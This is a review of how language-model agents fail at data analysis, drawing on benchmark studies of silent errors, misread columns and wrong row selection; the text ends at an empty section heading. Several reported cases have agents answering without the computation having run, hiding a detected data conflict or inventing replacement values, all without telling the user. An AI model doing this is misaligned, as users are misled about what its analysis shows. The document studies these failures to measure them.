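# Error patterns of language-model agents in data analysis and scientific computing

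## How an agent analyses data and what running the code reports

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, and uses the output to choose its next step. Companies and research groups use such agents to answer questions about data and to write scientific software. A user types a question in ordinary English, and the agent finds the tables, writes the queries or scripts, and returns a number, a chart or a short report. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent for its own staff, which runs on GPT-5.2 and works over a platform of 70,000 datasets.

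With that many tables, the person asking may never have opened the one the answer comes from. They see the answer, and perhaps an error message if the code crashed. So what the computer reports when an analysis goes wrong matters a lot, and in many cases it reports nothing.

### The loop

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DA-Code*, wrote the loop down formally for a simple agent of their own. At step $t$ the agent has a memory $m_t$, and its working environment (files, databases) is in a state $s_t$. From these the model produces an action and some code:

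$$a_{t+1},\ \text{code}_{t+1} = f(m_t, s_t)$$

The environment executes the code and returns an observation $o$, along with a new state:

$$o_{t+1},\ s_{t+1} = g(a_{t+1}, \text{code}_{t+1}, s_t)$$

The software adds the action, the code and the observation to the memory, and the cycle repeats until the agent ends the task or hits a limit. In the experiments, the limits were 20 steps and 300 seconds per action. The memory held at most the last 15 steps, so an agent that printed the column descriptions at step 1 no longer had them at step 17.

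The observation contains the execution feedback, which is whatever running the code returns, such as exceptions, warnings, printed values, tables, plots or scores. Huang and colleagues' agent could receive ordinary output, an error message, confirmation that the command ran but printed nothing, a rejection of a malformed or repeated action, or a notice that time had run out. The agent can learn from some of these that its code failed to run, but not that the code ran and answered a different question from the one asked.

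Agents also differ in how often they stop to look at intermediate output. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that span several databases. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and computed the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands and made about 30 model calls per question, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the more accurate of the two, even though it looked at intermediate output less often.

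### One request, step by step

Suppose a delivery company gives an agent a table with one row per parcel and asks, "Did average delivery time fall in the north region last year?" The agent works in Python with pandas, a common library for handling tables.

The agent first has to work out what the question means. "Last year" could be the previous calendar year or the past twelve months, and a wrong guess invalidates the whole analysis. The interpreter (the program that executes the Python) gives no feedback at this stage because no code has run yet. OpenAI's agent asks the user when a request is unclear and uses a default if the user doesn't reply. Xu and colleagues write that it may assume the last seven or 30 days when a question about business growth includes no dates.

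The agent next chooses files and columns. If it types `delivry_days` where the column is `delivery_days`, pandas raises an exception that names the missing column, and the agent can fix the spelling on its next turn. If it instead picks `transit_days`, a real column that leaves out the time a parcel spends in the warehouse, pandas raises no exception and correctly computes the wrong average. The interpreter can check that a column exists, but it has no access to the column semantics, meaning the entity, definition, coding and unit behind the values. People have this difficulty too. One OpenAI employee complained of near-identical tables where "some include logged-out users, some don't".

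The agent must also settle what quantity it is computing. Statisticians call this the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, in *What is Your Estimand?*, want researchers to state it in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. "Average delivery time" falls short of that standard, as some invented figures for two northern depots show:

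| | Year before | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 500 parcels, 2.2 days each | 900 parcels, 2.4 days each |
| Depot B | 500 parcels, 6.2 days each | 100 parcels, 6.4 days each |
| Average over all parcels | 4.2 days | 2.8 days |
| Average of the two depot averages | 4.2 days | 4.4 days |

Suppose two parcel depots both got slower, but the average customer waited less because most parcels moved to the faster depot. Averaging the two depots' average waits shows an increase, while averaging over all parcels shows a decrease, so the choice of average changes the answer to whether waits got shorter. Either average takes a line or two of code, and neither raises an exception. Ma and colleagues describe a real case of this error, in which an agent averaged the average ratings of books when it should have averaged the underlying reviews.

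The agent then chooses a method. It might run a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, in the form that treats every parcel as independent of the others. But parcels on the same late van are late together. The interpreter still returns a p-value (roughly, how surprising the difference would be if nothing had changed), and it will usually be too small.

The agent might write code that keeps only the rows where the region equals "North" when the file spells it "north". The code raises no exception. The filter returns an empty table, and the average of an empty column is `nan` ("not a number"). Python treats any less-than comparison with `nan` as false, so a script that ends by printing whether last year's average was lower will print `False`, which a hurried reader takes to mean that the average did not fall.

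An agent gets its most obvious feedback from running the code. If it pairs each parcel with every scan ever made at that parcel's depot, the program may run out of memory or time, and the agent gets an error or a timeout notice.

The agent has to interpret the number its code returns. Suppose the company exported the table on 2 January. Parcels still in transit have no delivery date, and pandas skips missing values by default when it takes an average. The average therefore leaves out the slowest December parcels, which makes last year's deliveries look faster than they were. A count of the missing values would reveal this, but the interpreter prints one only if the code includes it. Xu and colleagues list unhandled missing values, along with faulty joins and filters, among the mistakes that "can silently invalidate results".

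Finally, the agent writes its conclusion. It might write that the new sorting system cut delivery times, even though it only compared two averages. The interpreter returns no output or error for this claim because the claim is not code.

### Silent errors and non-delivery

Most of the mistakes above end in a silent error, a wrong result delivered as if it were right, with no exception or reported failure. If the agent never recovers from the memory crash, that mistake ends in non-delivery, where a run finishes without a usable answer because it crashed, timed out or gave up. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng et al., 2026) separates the two when classifying failed runs. In one of its cases, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying how to match the rows, and got a tidy 25-row table that paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. Non-delivery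 is less dangerous for users because they at least know that they have no answer.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of model-written scripts for construction safety, uses a slightly different definition of silent failure, in which a script runs without errors but gets the US workplace-safety rules wrong. It calculates the percentage of silent failures only over scripts that ran, so the result is not directly comparable with a percentage calculated over all tasks.

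An agent can also turn an error that raises an exception into a silent one. After the exception about `delivry_days`, it might swap in the closest-looking column, so that the code runs without an error message but produces a wrong number. Some agents have a stopping rule that encourages this. The baseline agent that Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) built for *KramaBench* feeds error messages and badly formatted output back to the model, by default for up to five rounds, and stops at the first valid output that the software can parse, even if the number in it is wrong.

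An agent can still detect an error that produces no error message. An empty table or an absurd average is also execution feedback, if the agent looks at it and treats it as a sign of trouble. When an intermediate query returns zero rows because of a bad join or filter, OpenAI's agent looks for the cause and tries again. Errors are harder to detect when the wrong result looks ordinary.

### P-values and held-out data

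A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. In the delivery example, the null hypothesis is that average delivery time did not change and that the difference between the two years is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. A small p-value means that the data fit the model poorly.

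A p-value does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. It also does not measure the size of an effect. With a million parcels, a fall of half an hour can produce a very small p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody used interim results to decide which analyses to present. The parcels on the late van violate the assumption of independence, which makes the p-value small, but the output does not show this. Misreadings of p-values are common, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found them even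 among people with advanced statistical training.

Other requests call for a prediction, such as which of next month's parcels will arrive late. The usual practice is to split the past data into training, validation and test sets. The agent fits versions of a predictive model on the training set, compares them on the validation set, and finally scores the best one on the test set. The test score estimates performance on new parcels only if the test set played no part in fitting or choosing the model. If an agent tries forty versions on the test set and reports the best one, its score is inflated, but the code runs without an error. This is one form of leakage, the use of information in training or selecting a model that would not be available in real use.

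### Where the evidence comes from

Most figures on agents' mistakes come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with reference answers. The benchmark scores the agent against the reference answer for each task, such as a value or code. Three general benchmarks recur in this literature.

KramaBench has 104 tasks over about 1,700 real files from six fields, including archaeology, astronomy and wildfire prevention. The agent has to find the relevant files itself. Lai and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task and had two people who had not designed the task rebuild the solution independently. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, exploratory analysis and machine learning, with an average of 5.7 files per task. Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) took the 450 questions in DABstep from the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. The agent has to combine written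 manuals with tables, one of which has over 100,000 transactions. The 378 hard questions are variants of only 23 core questions with the month, merchant or threshold changed, so an agent that misreads one rule in a manual can fail a whole group of related tasks.

A benchmark can show how often different models' final answers differ from the reference on the same tasks, but the scores need careful interpretation because scoring rules differ. DA-Code gives a table one point if the required columns match exactly and zero otherwise. In the 2025 version of KramaBench, an approximate numerical answer with relative error $e$ earns $1/(1+e)$, so an answer twice as large as the reference still gets half a point.

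A reference answer can itself be wrong. Ma and colleagues cite a check that found annotation errors in more than half the items of two database-query benchmarks. A reference answer also allows only one estimand, so an agent that reports 4.4 days against a reference of 2.8 is marked wrong even if the user wanted to know how the depots were doing. For this reason, *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark of cause-and-effect analyses, argues that evaluations should validate the target quantity itself. Some questions have no reference answer. Ma and colleagues left out "why are my sales going down?" because it has no single stable answer.

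A correct answer does not prove that the analysis was sound, either. *DSGym*, a framework for testing data-science agents, showed that agents can solve a substantial portion of existing benchmark tasks without using the data. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on KramaBench, and both scored far higher on final answers than on the share of expected steps that a judge model could find in their code. The agents may have taken other valid routes, or the judge may have missed steps, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

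To find out what went wrong, someone has to read the code and the logs. In Ma and colleagues' audit, two authors read 30 failed runs and defined five kinds of failure, such as a plan that would have failed even if the agent had executed it perfectly. GPT-5 then labelled 196 failed runs. When an author checked 30 of its labels, 20 matched exactly, and a second judge model agreed only moderately on the main categories. But all of them ranked the kinds of failure in the same order, and Ma and colleagues rely on that ranking more than on the exact shares. An audit can locate the line where an analysis went wrong, which a score cannot do, but its findings depend on which runs it includes. Yan and colleagues audited only runs that scored zero, so they could not see correct answers produced by faulty code or the partly right numbers that KramaBench gives credit for.

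The remaining kind of evidence comes from planted traps. Researchers put a known fault into the data or the run and watch what the agent does. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), they compared 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. Both runs in a pair had the same task, model and prompt, and only one contained an injected error. The quantity of interest is the difference

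$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{injected}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{clean})$$

Because the injected error is the only difference by design, the researchers can attribute the extra wrong answers to it, which they could not do from a benchmark score or an audit.

A trap can also show whether an agent is analysing the data or recalling a known answer. The LaLonde data, on an American job-training programme, are so well known that a model may remember the answer, a gain in earnings of 1,794 dollars. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) disguised the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts. If the agent had been reciting the known figure, its estimates would have stayed near it. They moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so the agent was working from the data.

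Traps are a poor way to measure how often faults occur in real data. Ma and colleagues corrupted clean public data, for instance by swapping zeros and letter Os in the identifiers of government contracts, and kept the answers from the clean originals. This tests whether an agent can cope with such damage, but not how often real contract files contain it. Experimenters can also plant only the faults they have thought of.

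## How often failed analyses run without an error

When an agent's analysis fails, the user usually gets a wrong answer rather than an error message. Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR, an existing data-science agent, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) on all 1,054 tasks in KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. Of these runs, 580 scored zero. In 405 of those 580 (69.8%), DS-STAR returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

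Only 84 of the 1,054 runs delivered nothing, so silent errors were nearly five times as common as non-delivery. Of the 970 runs that delivered something, 41.8% were silent errors. These errors got past DS-STAR's existing checking step, in which a model reviews the plan against the code and its output.

Yan and colleagues gave each silent error one primary category and reported the rates as percentages of delivered results. The last column gives these rates as shares of the 405 silent errors, and the third row was calculated by subtraction.

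| Primary error | Share of delivered results | Share of silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | about 42% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | about 30% |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data, together | about 11.8% | about 28% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 100% |

Roughly seven in ten silent errors came from choosing or reshaping the data. In the parcel example, a scope error would be averaging over all regions when the question was only about the north.

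The 405 errors are not all independent. DS-STAR answered 32.9% of DABStep's 450 questions correctly, so about 302 of the 580 zero scores came from that benchmark, which contains groups of near-identical questions.

How often an agent fails to produce a result also depends on the software around the model. Yan and colleagues ran six existing agents on the same DeepSeek model. On DA-Code, DS-STAR produced a result for 96.8% of tasks, while DS-Guru, the baseline agent from KramaBench, produced one for 70.8%. A fair comparison of crash rates between models therefore has to use the same agent software for each.

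### Crashes as a share of failures

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, made agents find their own data. They built 1,009 tasks from notebooks on Kaggle, a site where people publish datasets and analyses. Each task puts the agent in a file system with 980 files on average, of which it typically needs one or two. The researchers then sampled 200 failures at random and sorted them by hand according to the stage where the run went wrong:

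- In a data discovery error, the agent does not find the relevant files.
- In a task understanding error, it misreads the question or the data.
- In a code generation error, the logic of the analysis is wrong.
- In an execution error, the run crashes, times out or lacks a software package it needs.

For GPT-5.5, execution errors made up 6.5% of failures, compared with 44.0% for code generation, 33.0% for data discovery and 16.5% for task understanding. Fixing every execution error would therefore have removed only a small part of the failures. Some of the other 93.5% may not have been silent, because an agent that never finds its files may say so.

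Ma and colleagues also found few crashes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1,560 runs on their Data Agent Benchmark, and runtime errors, such as failed calls to the model or requests that took over 600 seconds, were rare. The 196 wrong answers that GPT-5 labelled broke down as follows:

| Failure | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation of a sound plan | 57% |
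| Plan that could not give the right answer | 31% |
| Wrong table or column | 11% |
| Gave up before planning | 1% |

Many of the implementation errors were faulty search patterns. One agent had to extract publication years from free text. It collected every four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 and kept the smallest, so a book from 2004 could get the year 1932 from the middle of its ISBN. Another agent searched patient records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". Both patterns are valid code, so neither raises an exception.

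Choosing the wrong data caused 11% of wrong answers in Ma and colleagues' study and 33% of GPT-5.5's failures in CODA-BENCH. The difference probably reflects the tasks more than the agents. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of every database and hints about its quirks, whereas the agents in CODA-BENCH had to search through hundreds of similar files with no descriptions. A company with a good data catalogue should expect a rate closer to 11%.

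### Errors that spread, and results misread

People rarely ask only one question of their data, and an early silent error can make later answers wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 analysis sessions with 2,225 requests, or turns, in total. In a session about Netflix, the user changes a cutoff for film length at turn 18, for that question only. At turn 24, the user asks for the scores from turn 12, before a penalty changed them. The agent has to keep track of which version of the analysis each question refers to.

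Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, answered 48.45% of turns correctly on average. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5, labelled 3,207 wrong turns from a sample of the sessions. The share labelled as long-horizon errors ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. Xu and colleagues use this term for errors in which the agent forgot something relevant, used the wrong version of the analysis, or built on an earlier mistake.

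The most common of these was the cascade error, in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong intermediate result left by an earlier mistake. The code for that turn is correct, so a reviewer who reads only that turn will not find the fault.

Xu and colleagues tested whether stored results were part of the problem by rerunning GPT-5.4 and clearing all its variables once per session, while keeping the conversation. This slightly improved sessions where the agent had been doing badly but substantially harmed those where it had been doing well, which is consistent with some agents carrying bad results forward. Agents also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, which gave them fewer chances to notice bad results.

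An agent can also compute a correct number and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b multiple-choice questions about series of measurements. When the models worked through code alone, they answered 63% correctly. A judge model found that 4% of all answers, right and wrong, had coding mistakes that affected the result, and 33% had misinterpreted results. One answer could have several problems.

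In one case, the agent had to describe how the period of a square wave changed. Its code worked as intended, finding the points where the series switched between positive and negative. The switches stopped halfway through, and the agent concluded that the wave had stopped, when the pattern had actually changed.

In another run, the agent got repeated syntax errors when it tried to compute a correlation. It finally wrote, "I'll assume that the correlation is positive", and chose that option. A user who saw only the chosen option would not know that the calculation had never run. Code agents based 6.4% of their answers on something other than code results, and their accuracy on those answers dropped to 42.0%.

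Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, looked only at reasoning. They asked 15 models questions about scientific datasets and collected a written analysis and a final answer from each, so crashes do not come into it. They then labelled the first error in each wrong response. The parcel question from the previous section can illustrate their five types:

| Error | Parcel example |
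|---|---|
| Scope | Analysing every region when the question is about the north |
| Variable | Using `transit_days` for total delivery time |
| Function | Choosing a test that treats parcels on the same van as independent |
| Relationship | Getting the direction or strength of a link between van age and delays wrong |
| Conclusion | Crediting the new sorting system after comparing only two averages |

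The main type of error depended on the task. Function errors were most frequent in prediction, at 37.7%. Relationship errors were most frequent, at 32.1%, when the models had to explain the process behind an outcome. Conclusion errors peaked at 10.2% in statistical inference questions, where models misjudged whether a result was significant.

These percentages cannot go into one ranking, because the researchers were counting different things:

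| Study | What they counted | Labels for each case | Where a crash belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Runs that scored zero | One | Outside the five categories |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed runs | One | Execution error |
| Ma and colleagues | Wrong answers | Usually one | Separate class for runtime errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong turns within a session | One | No separate class |
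| Rechtorík and colleagues | All answers, right and wrong | Several | Separate labels for code trouble |
| Shi and colleagues | Wrong answers | First error only | Does not arise |

If an agent joined two tables on badly matched identifiers, Yan and colleagues would probably call this a transformation error, Zhang and colleagues a code generation error, and Ma and colleagues an implementation error. If the user then asked five more questions about the joined table, Xu and colleagues could also count five cascade errors.

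### Whether stronger models fail differently

One might expect stronger models to crash less, with more of their remaining failures coming from method and interpretation. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker Kimi-K2.6, using the same agent software, OpenHands, for both. GPT-5.5 failed 40.3% of all tasks and Kimi-K2.6 failed 56.2%. Multiplying those rates by the shares of each error gives an estimate per 100 tasks:

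| Main cause | GPT-5.5, share of failures | Kimi-K2.6, share of failures | GPT-5.5, per 100 tasks | Kimi-K2.6, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data discovery | 33.0% | 40.7% | 13.3 | 22.9 |
| Task understanding | 16.5% | 12.0% | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Code generation | 44.0% | 34.7% | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Execution | 6.5% | 12.6% | 2.6 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.5, the stronger model, crashed less than half as often as Kimi-K2.6. Per 100 tasks, the two models made about the same number of errors in analysis logic and in understanding the question. Almost all of GPT-5.5's advantage came from finding the right files and keeping the code running. Faulty logic made up a larger share of its failures because it had fewer failures of other kinds.

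The estimates are rough. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 200 failures per model, which would mean 13 crashes for GPT-5.5 and 25 for Kimi-K2.6. The two-point gap in code generation is well within sampling error.

The data discovery figures have better support, because Zhang and colleagues also recorded which files each agent used. GPT-5.5 used exactly the right files in 82.1% of tasks and Kimi-K2.6 in 71.5%. This 10.6-point gap is close to the 9.6 points in the table. On a harder set of 119 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 68.9% when the researchers told it where the files were, so it still failed almost a third of the tasks with that help.

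Shi and colleagues report a similar shift in reasoning errors. The small, older models Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B often chose the wrong variables, with error rates frequently above 30%. Stronger models did this less often. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 mostly failed by choosing or applying the wrong method, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer method errors and more errors about how variables relate.

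Part of this shift may come from labelling only the first error. Suppose two models each choose a wrong method in 20% of the analyses in which they picked the right variable. The weak model picks the wrong variable in 30 of 100 analyses, so 70 can receive a method label, and 14 do. The strong model picks the wrong variable in 5, so 95 can receive a method label, and 19 do. The strong model appears to make more method errors, although both models are equally good at choosing a method.

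Shi and colleagues adjust for this kind of problem with a normalised error rate,

$$\text{NER}_E(S) = \frac{n_E(S)}{o_E(S)}$$

where $n_E(S)$ is the number of errors of type $E$ in a set of answers $S$, and $o_E(S)$ is the number of answers in which that error could have occurred. The adjustment works in the example only if $o_E$ leaves out answers that had already failed at an earlier stage. Shi and colleagues themselves attribute the shift to better early steps and not to worse reasoning later on.

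The evidence that stronger models crash less is reasonable but limited, since the direct comparison covers only two models from two companies, both older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence that stronger models make more errors of method in absolute terms is weaker, and the CODA-BENCH figures count against that claim.

### How far to trust the counts

Models assigned many of these labels, and models do not always agree with people or with each other. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 relabel their failed runs, the share labeled as incorrect plans rose from 31% to 42%, and the share labeled as incorrect implementations fell from 57% to 44%.

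The definitions partly explain this. Ma and colleagues give averaging the average ratings of books as an example of a bad plan. But they tell the judge to count a very similar mistake, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records, as bad implementation. A judge could reasonably put the same faulty average in either category.

People also have trouble with these categories. Rechtorík and colleagues had two authors label 36 examples independently, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.565, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge they chose, gpt-oss-120b, matched the manual labels 90.3% of the time, but it was also one of the two models under study. Xu and colleagues asked people to label 200 errors without seeing Codex's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 81.5%. On another 200, where people first saw Codex's label and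 the evidence for it, agreement was 89.0%.

This problem affects the split between silent errors and non-delivery much less. Software can record whether a run delivered an answer, and the benchmark can score that answer. Someone still has to read the answer to see whether the agent admitted a problem, but that is easier than deciding whether a bad average came from the plan or the code.

Giving each failure a single label also hides which errors occur together. Rechtorík and colleagues let the judge assign several labels. Of the code agents' answers that used the wrong method, 95% also misinterpreted a result and 85% relied on an unsupported assumption. Recording the earliest error can still be useful, because later work often cannot repair it. An agent that has loaded the wrong file will not get the right answer by debugging its code.

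A more serious objection is that the reference answers may be wrong. Ma and colleagues cite error rates of 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow, two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. In Zhang and colleagues' quality control, human reviewers rejected 144 of 1,153 questions that had already passed an automated process meant to remove ambiguous and defective ones.

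None of these figures comes from the benchmarks in the DS-STAR audit, but it is possible to work out how much bad references would matter there. Let $x$ be the fraction of the 405 silent errors that were really correct answers. Removing them from the failures leaves a silent share of

$$\frac{405(1-x)}{580-405x}$$

If a quarter of the silent errors were actually correct answers, silent errors would fall from 69.8% of failures to about 63%, and if half were correct, to about 54%. They would stop being the majority only if more than 57% of them were correct. That would require many wrong reference answers, and even when the reference is wrong, the agent's answer may be wrong too.

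Some answers are defensible even though they do not match the reference, such as the average of the two depot averages. But if the agent does not say which average it used, the user may misinterpret the number. Whether such an answer counts as a silent error depends on whether the agent disclosed its choice, and scoring against a single reference does not capture that.

Scoring errors can also hide failures. Ma and colleagues' scoring scripts accept a response that contains the complete correct answer even if it also contains wrong information. In LongDS-Bench, people rechecked 450 verdicts by the model that scored the answers and disagreed with 31. The model had passed a wrong answer in 22 of those cases and failed a correct one in nine.

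The overall failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because researchers choose hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite any question that too many other models could solve. An agent that fails 40% of such questions may do far better on a routine monthly report, and its mix of errors may also differ.

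## Misread columns and wrongly selected or joined rows

In Yan and colleagues' audit, roughly seven in ten silent errors came from choosing or reshaping the data. These mistakes are hard to notice because a table operation can be valid but wrong for the analysis. Pandas can average any column of numbers, and a database can join tables on any two columns it can compare, whatever the values stand for.

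*EcoTable* (2026), a study of using language models to combine tables, describes a case in which the model's code split a column named `Full_Address`, then stopped with an error when it tried to clean a nonexistent column named `Address`. It also describes a mistake that doesn't stop the code. A model may treat two columns as joinable because they have similar names and share values such as "PN-8832". If one column holds part numbers and the other holds purchase note numbers, the join runs without an error but pairs parts with unrelated purchase notes whose numbers happen to match.

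### A column with another meaning

Suppose a delivery company surveys its customers and asks an agent, "Which carrier do customers rate higher?" The agent finds this (invented) table:

| Parcel | Carrier | `score` | `days_late` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Red | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Red | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Red | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Blue | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Blue | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | Blue | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | Blue | 4 | 2 |

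The agent groups the rows by carrier and averages `score`. Red gets (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5, and Blue gets (4 + 5 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 4.0. The agent picks the larger average and reports that customers prefer Blue.

The arithmetic is right, but on the survey form 1 meant "very satisfied" and 5 meant "very dissatisfied". Replacing each score $s$ with $6 - s$ reverses the scale and gives Red 4.5 and Blue 2.0, so customers prefer Red.

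The interpreter returns two ordinary averages and no warning. A data dictionary, a document that defines each column, would show whether the agent had read the column correctly. The delivery times in the table are also a clue. Blue's parcels were 2.5 days late on average and Red's only 0.25, and it would be strange for customers to prefer the later carrier. But the agent will notice this only if it looks at a column that the question didn't mention.

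Real tables often contain columns that are easy to confuse. *MRT at IberLEF-2025 PRESTA Task* (2025), which describes a table question-answering system, reports confusion between `Edad` ("age" in Spanish) and `Edad_recodificada`, a coarser version of it. In *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), a study of plain-language questions about road crashes, some models used a bicycle or commercial-vehicle column to analyse motorcycles. In a subtler case, Ma and colleagues point out that an agent has to compute stock volatility from adjusted closing prices. When a company splits each share into two, the raw closing price roughly halves although nobody has lost money, so volatility computed from raw prices is far too high.

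Sometimes the table doesn't settle which column is right. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answerable questions about spreadsheets and CSV files and damaged the files so that they no longer supported an answer. In a staff-evaluation file, they renamed one column so that two had the header "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the two columns and found that they differed in 399 of 619 rows. It then chose the one that pandas had loaded as `Total Score` over `Total Score.1`. But pandas adds ".1" to the second of two identical headers, so the suffix doesn't show which column is the real total.

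GPT-5.5 reported an average of 3.93, with 58.48% of staff rated as high performers. The other column gives a similar average, 3.96, but 69.79% high performers. The model had counted the mismatched rows but did not mention the conflict in its answer.

The researchers also deleted the total score from the same file. Gemini 3 Pro made up a replacement by averaging four sub-scores, on the grounds that they used a matching scale, and reported that 16.16% were high performers. The real share was either 58% or 70%, depending on which of the two columns above held the true totals.

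Across all the damaged files, a model earned one point if it declined to answer or asked for clarification for the right reason, half a point if it noticed the problem but answered anyway, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5.5 did best of eight models, with 24.21% of the available points. Claude Sonnet 5 got 13.58% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 6.98%. The models' pooled score was 16.49% when the researchers had removed something from the data, but only 0.46% when they had planted a contradiction, such as a repeated header.

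The researchers planted every fault, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. The scoring is also strict. A best guess with a clearly stated assumption earns at most half a point, even though many users would prefer that kind of answer. But the models seldom stated an assumption, and on one of the two question sets, 74.8% of the failures were answers that gave no sign of a problem.

Shi, Liu and colleagues found that unfamiliar column names did much less harm. They tested this by replacing a header with an exact synonym, so that the question still had one right answer.

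### Codes and gaps read as values

Many files use a number to mean "no answer". Suppose three more Red customers ignored the survey and the company recorded each as a 9. If an agent counts the 9s as scores, Red's average rises from 1.5 to (6 + 27) / 7, or about 4.7. Even an agent that knows low scores are good would then pick Blue, whose average is 4.0.

The code also runs without a warning when the agent treats a 9 that means "no answer" as a rating on a five-point scale. This error is easier to find than a reversed scale because the agent only has to print the smallest and largest values, and a maximum of 9 is obviously wrong. If "no answer" were recorded as 3, the range would look normal, and the agent would need the data dictionary or someone who had worked on the survey to find the error.

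A blank cell can be just as ambiguous. If three orders are recorded as 10, 20 and blank, the average is 15 when the blank is skipped and 10 when it is counted as zero. Zero is correct if a blank means the customer paid nothing, but not if the clerk forgot to enter the amount. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, found cases where agents and reference answers handled blanks differently and the documentation gave no rule.

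Skipping blanks can also change which records the agent is describing. In another TrustDABench file, the researchers erased the transaction amount for one of 21 suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the number of transactions over 21 suppliers and the amount over 20, then presented the two averages together as if they covered the same group, although it had seen both counts. Counting the filled cells in each column reveals that an amount is missing, but only the company can supply it.

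The error analysis in *OGDA* (2026), a paper on data agents, separates mistakes in loading and cleaning data from the choice of a wrong file or column. Its cleaning category includes mishandled headers, skipped rows, duplicates and misread dates. An agent can therefore choose the right file and column and still compute with the wrong values.

### The wrong population or period

An agent can understand every column and still analyse the wrong rows. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that had to select job records by searching both the education requirement column and the free-text job descriptions. The agent filtered only the column, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, a shortfall of 23%. The missing records may also differ from the rest, for instance if some kinds of employer tend to put their requirements in the description.

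The agent got back a large, normal-looking table. Only someone who knew roughly how many records to expect, or how employers fill in the form, would find the count of 9,073 suspicious.

Some wrong selections are easier to notice in the output. One of Ma and colleagues' agents had to find highly rated children's books, and it added unrequested limits of 200 reviews and 500 books. A result with exactly 200 rows suggests that the query may have cut it off.

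Logical conditions can also change the population. The crash study found queries that grouped AND and OR incorrectly. Suppose someone wants the fatal crashes of 2023 and 2024, and the model writes:

`year = 2023 OR year = 2024 AND severity = 'fatal'`

SQL applies AND before OR, so the query returns every crash from 2023, however minor, but only the fatal crashes from 2024. This makes 2023 look much worse than it was. Counting the rows by year and severity would reveal the mistake, and putting brackets around the two year conditions would fix it.

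Agents can also use a date column that records the wrong event. TrustDABench took a workbook with ten sheets, one for each month from January to October, listing the staff employed at the time. It merged all 8,867 rows into one sheet and removed the month names. When asked for the store with the oldest staff in each month, GPT-5.5 detected that the month was missing and used the month in which each person was hired instead. Its table ran from July 2017 to October 2025, although the original workbook covered only ten months. GPT-5.5 disclosed that it had used the hire date, so a careful reader could have caught the substitution.

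Tables also contain rows that are not observations. If a column holds 10, 20 and 30 with a total of 60 underneath, averaging all four rows gives 30 instead of 20. Shi, Liu and colleagues added summaries, samples and test records to tables, each labelled as such in the table. Of the 12 harmless changes they tried, this one caused the most new errors for every model. The models could have read the labels but failed to check what each row stood for.

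In a long session, the agent also has to keep track of which selection is current, because rows selected for an earlier question look just as valid as the rows for the current one. Xu and colleagues found that the five models in LongDS-Bench correctly answered 44.4% of requests that set up a new part of the analysis, but only 22.2% of requests that returned to an earlier version.

### A filter value that never occurs

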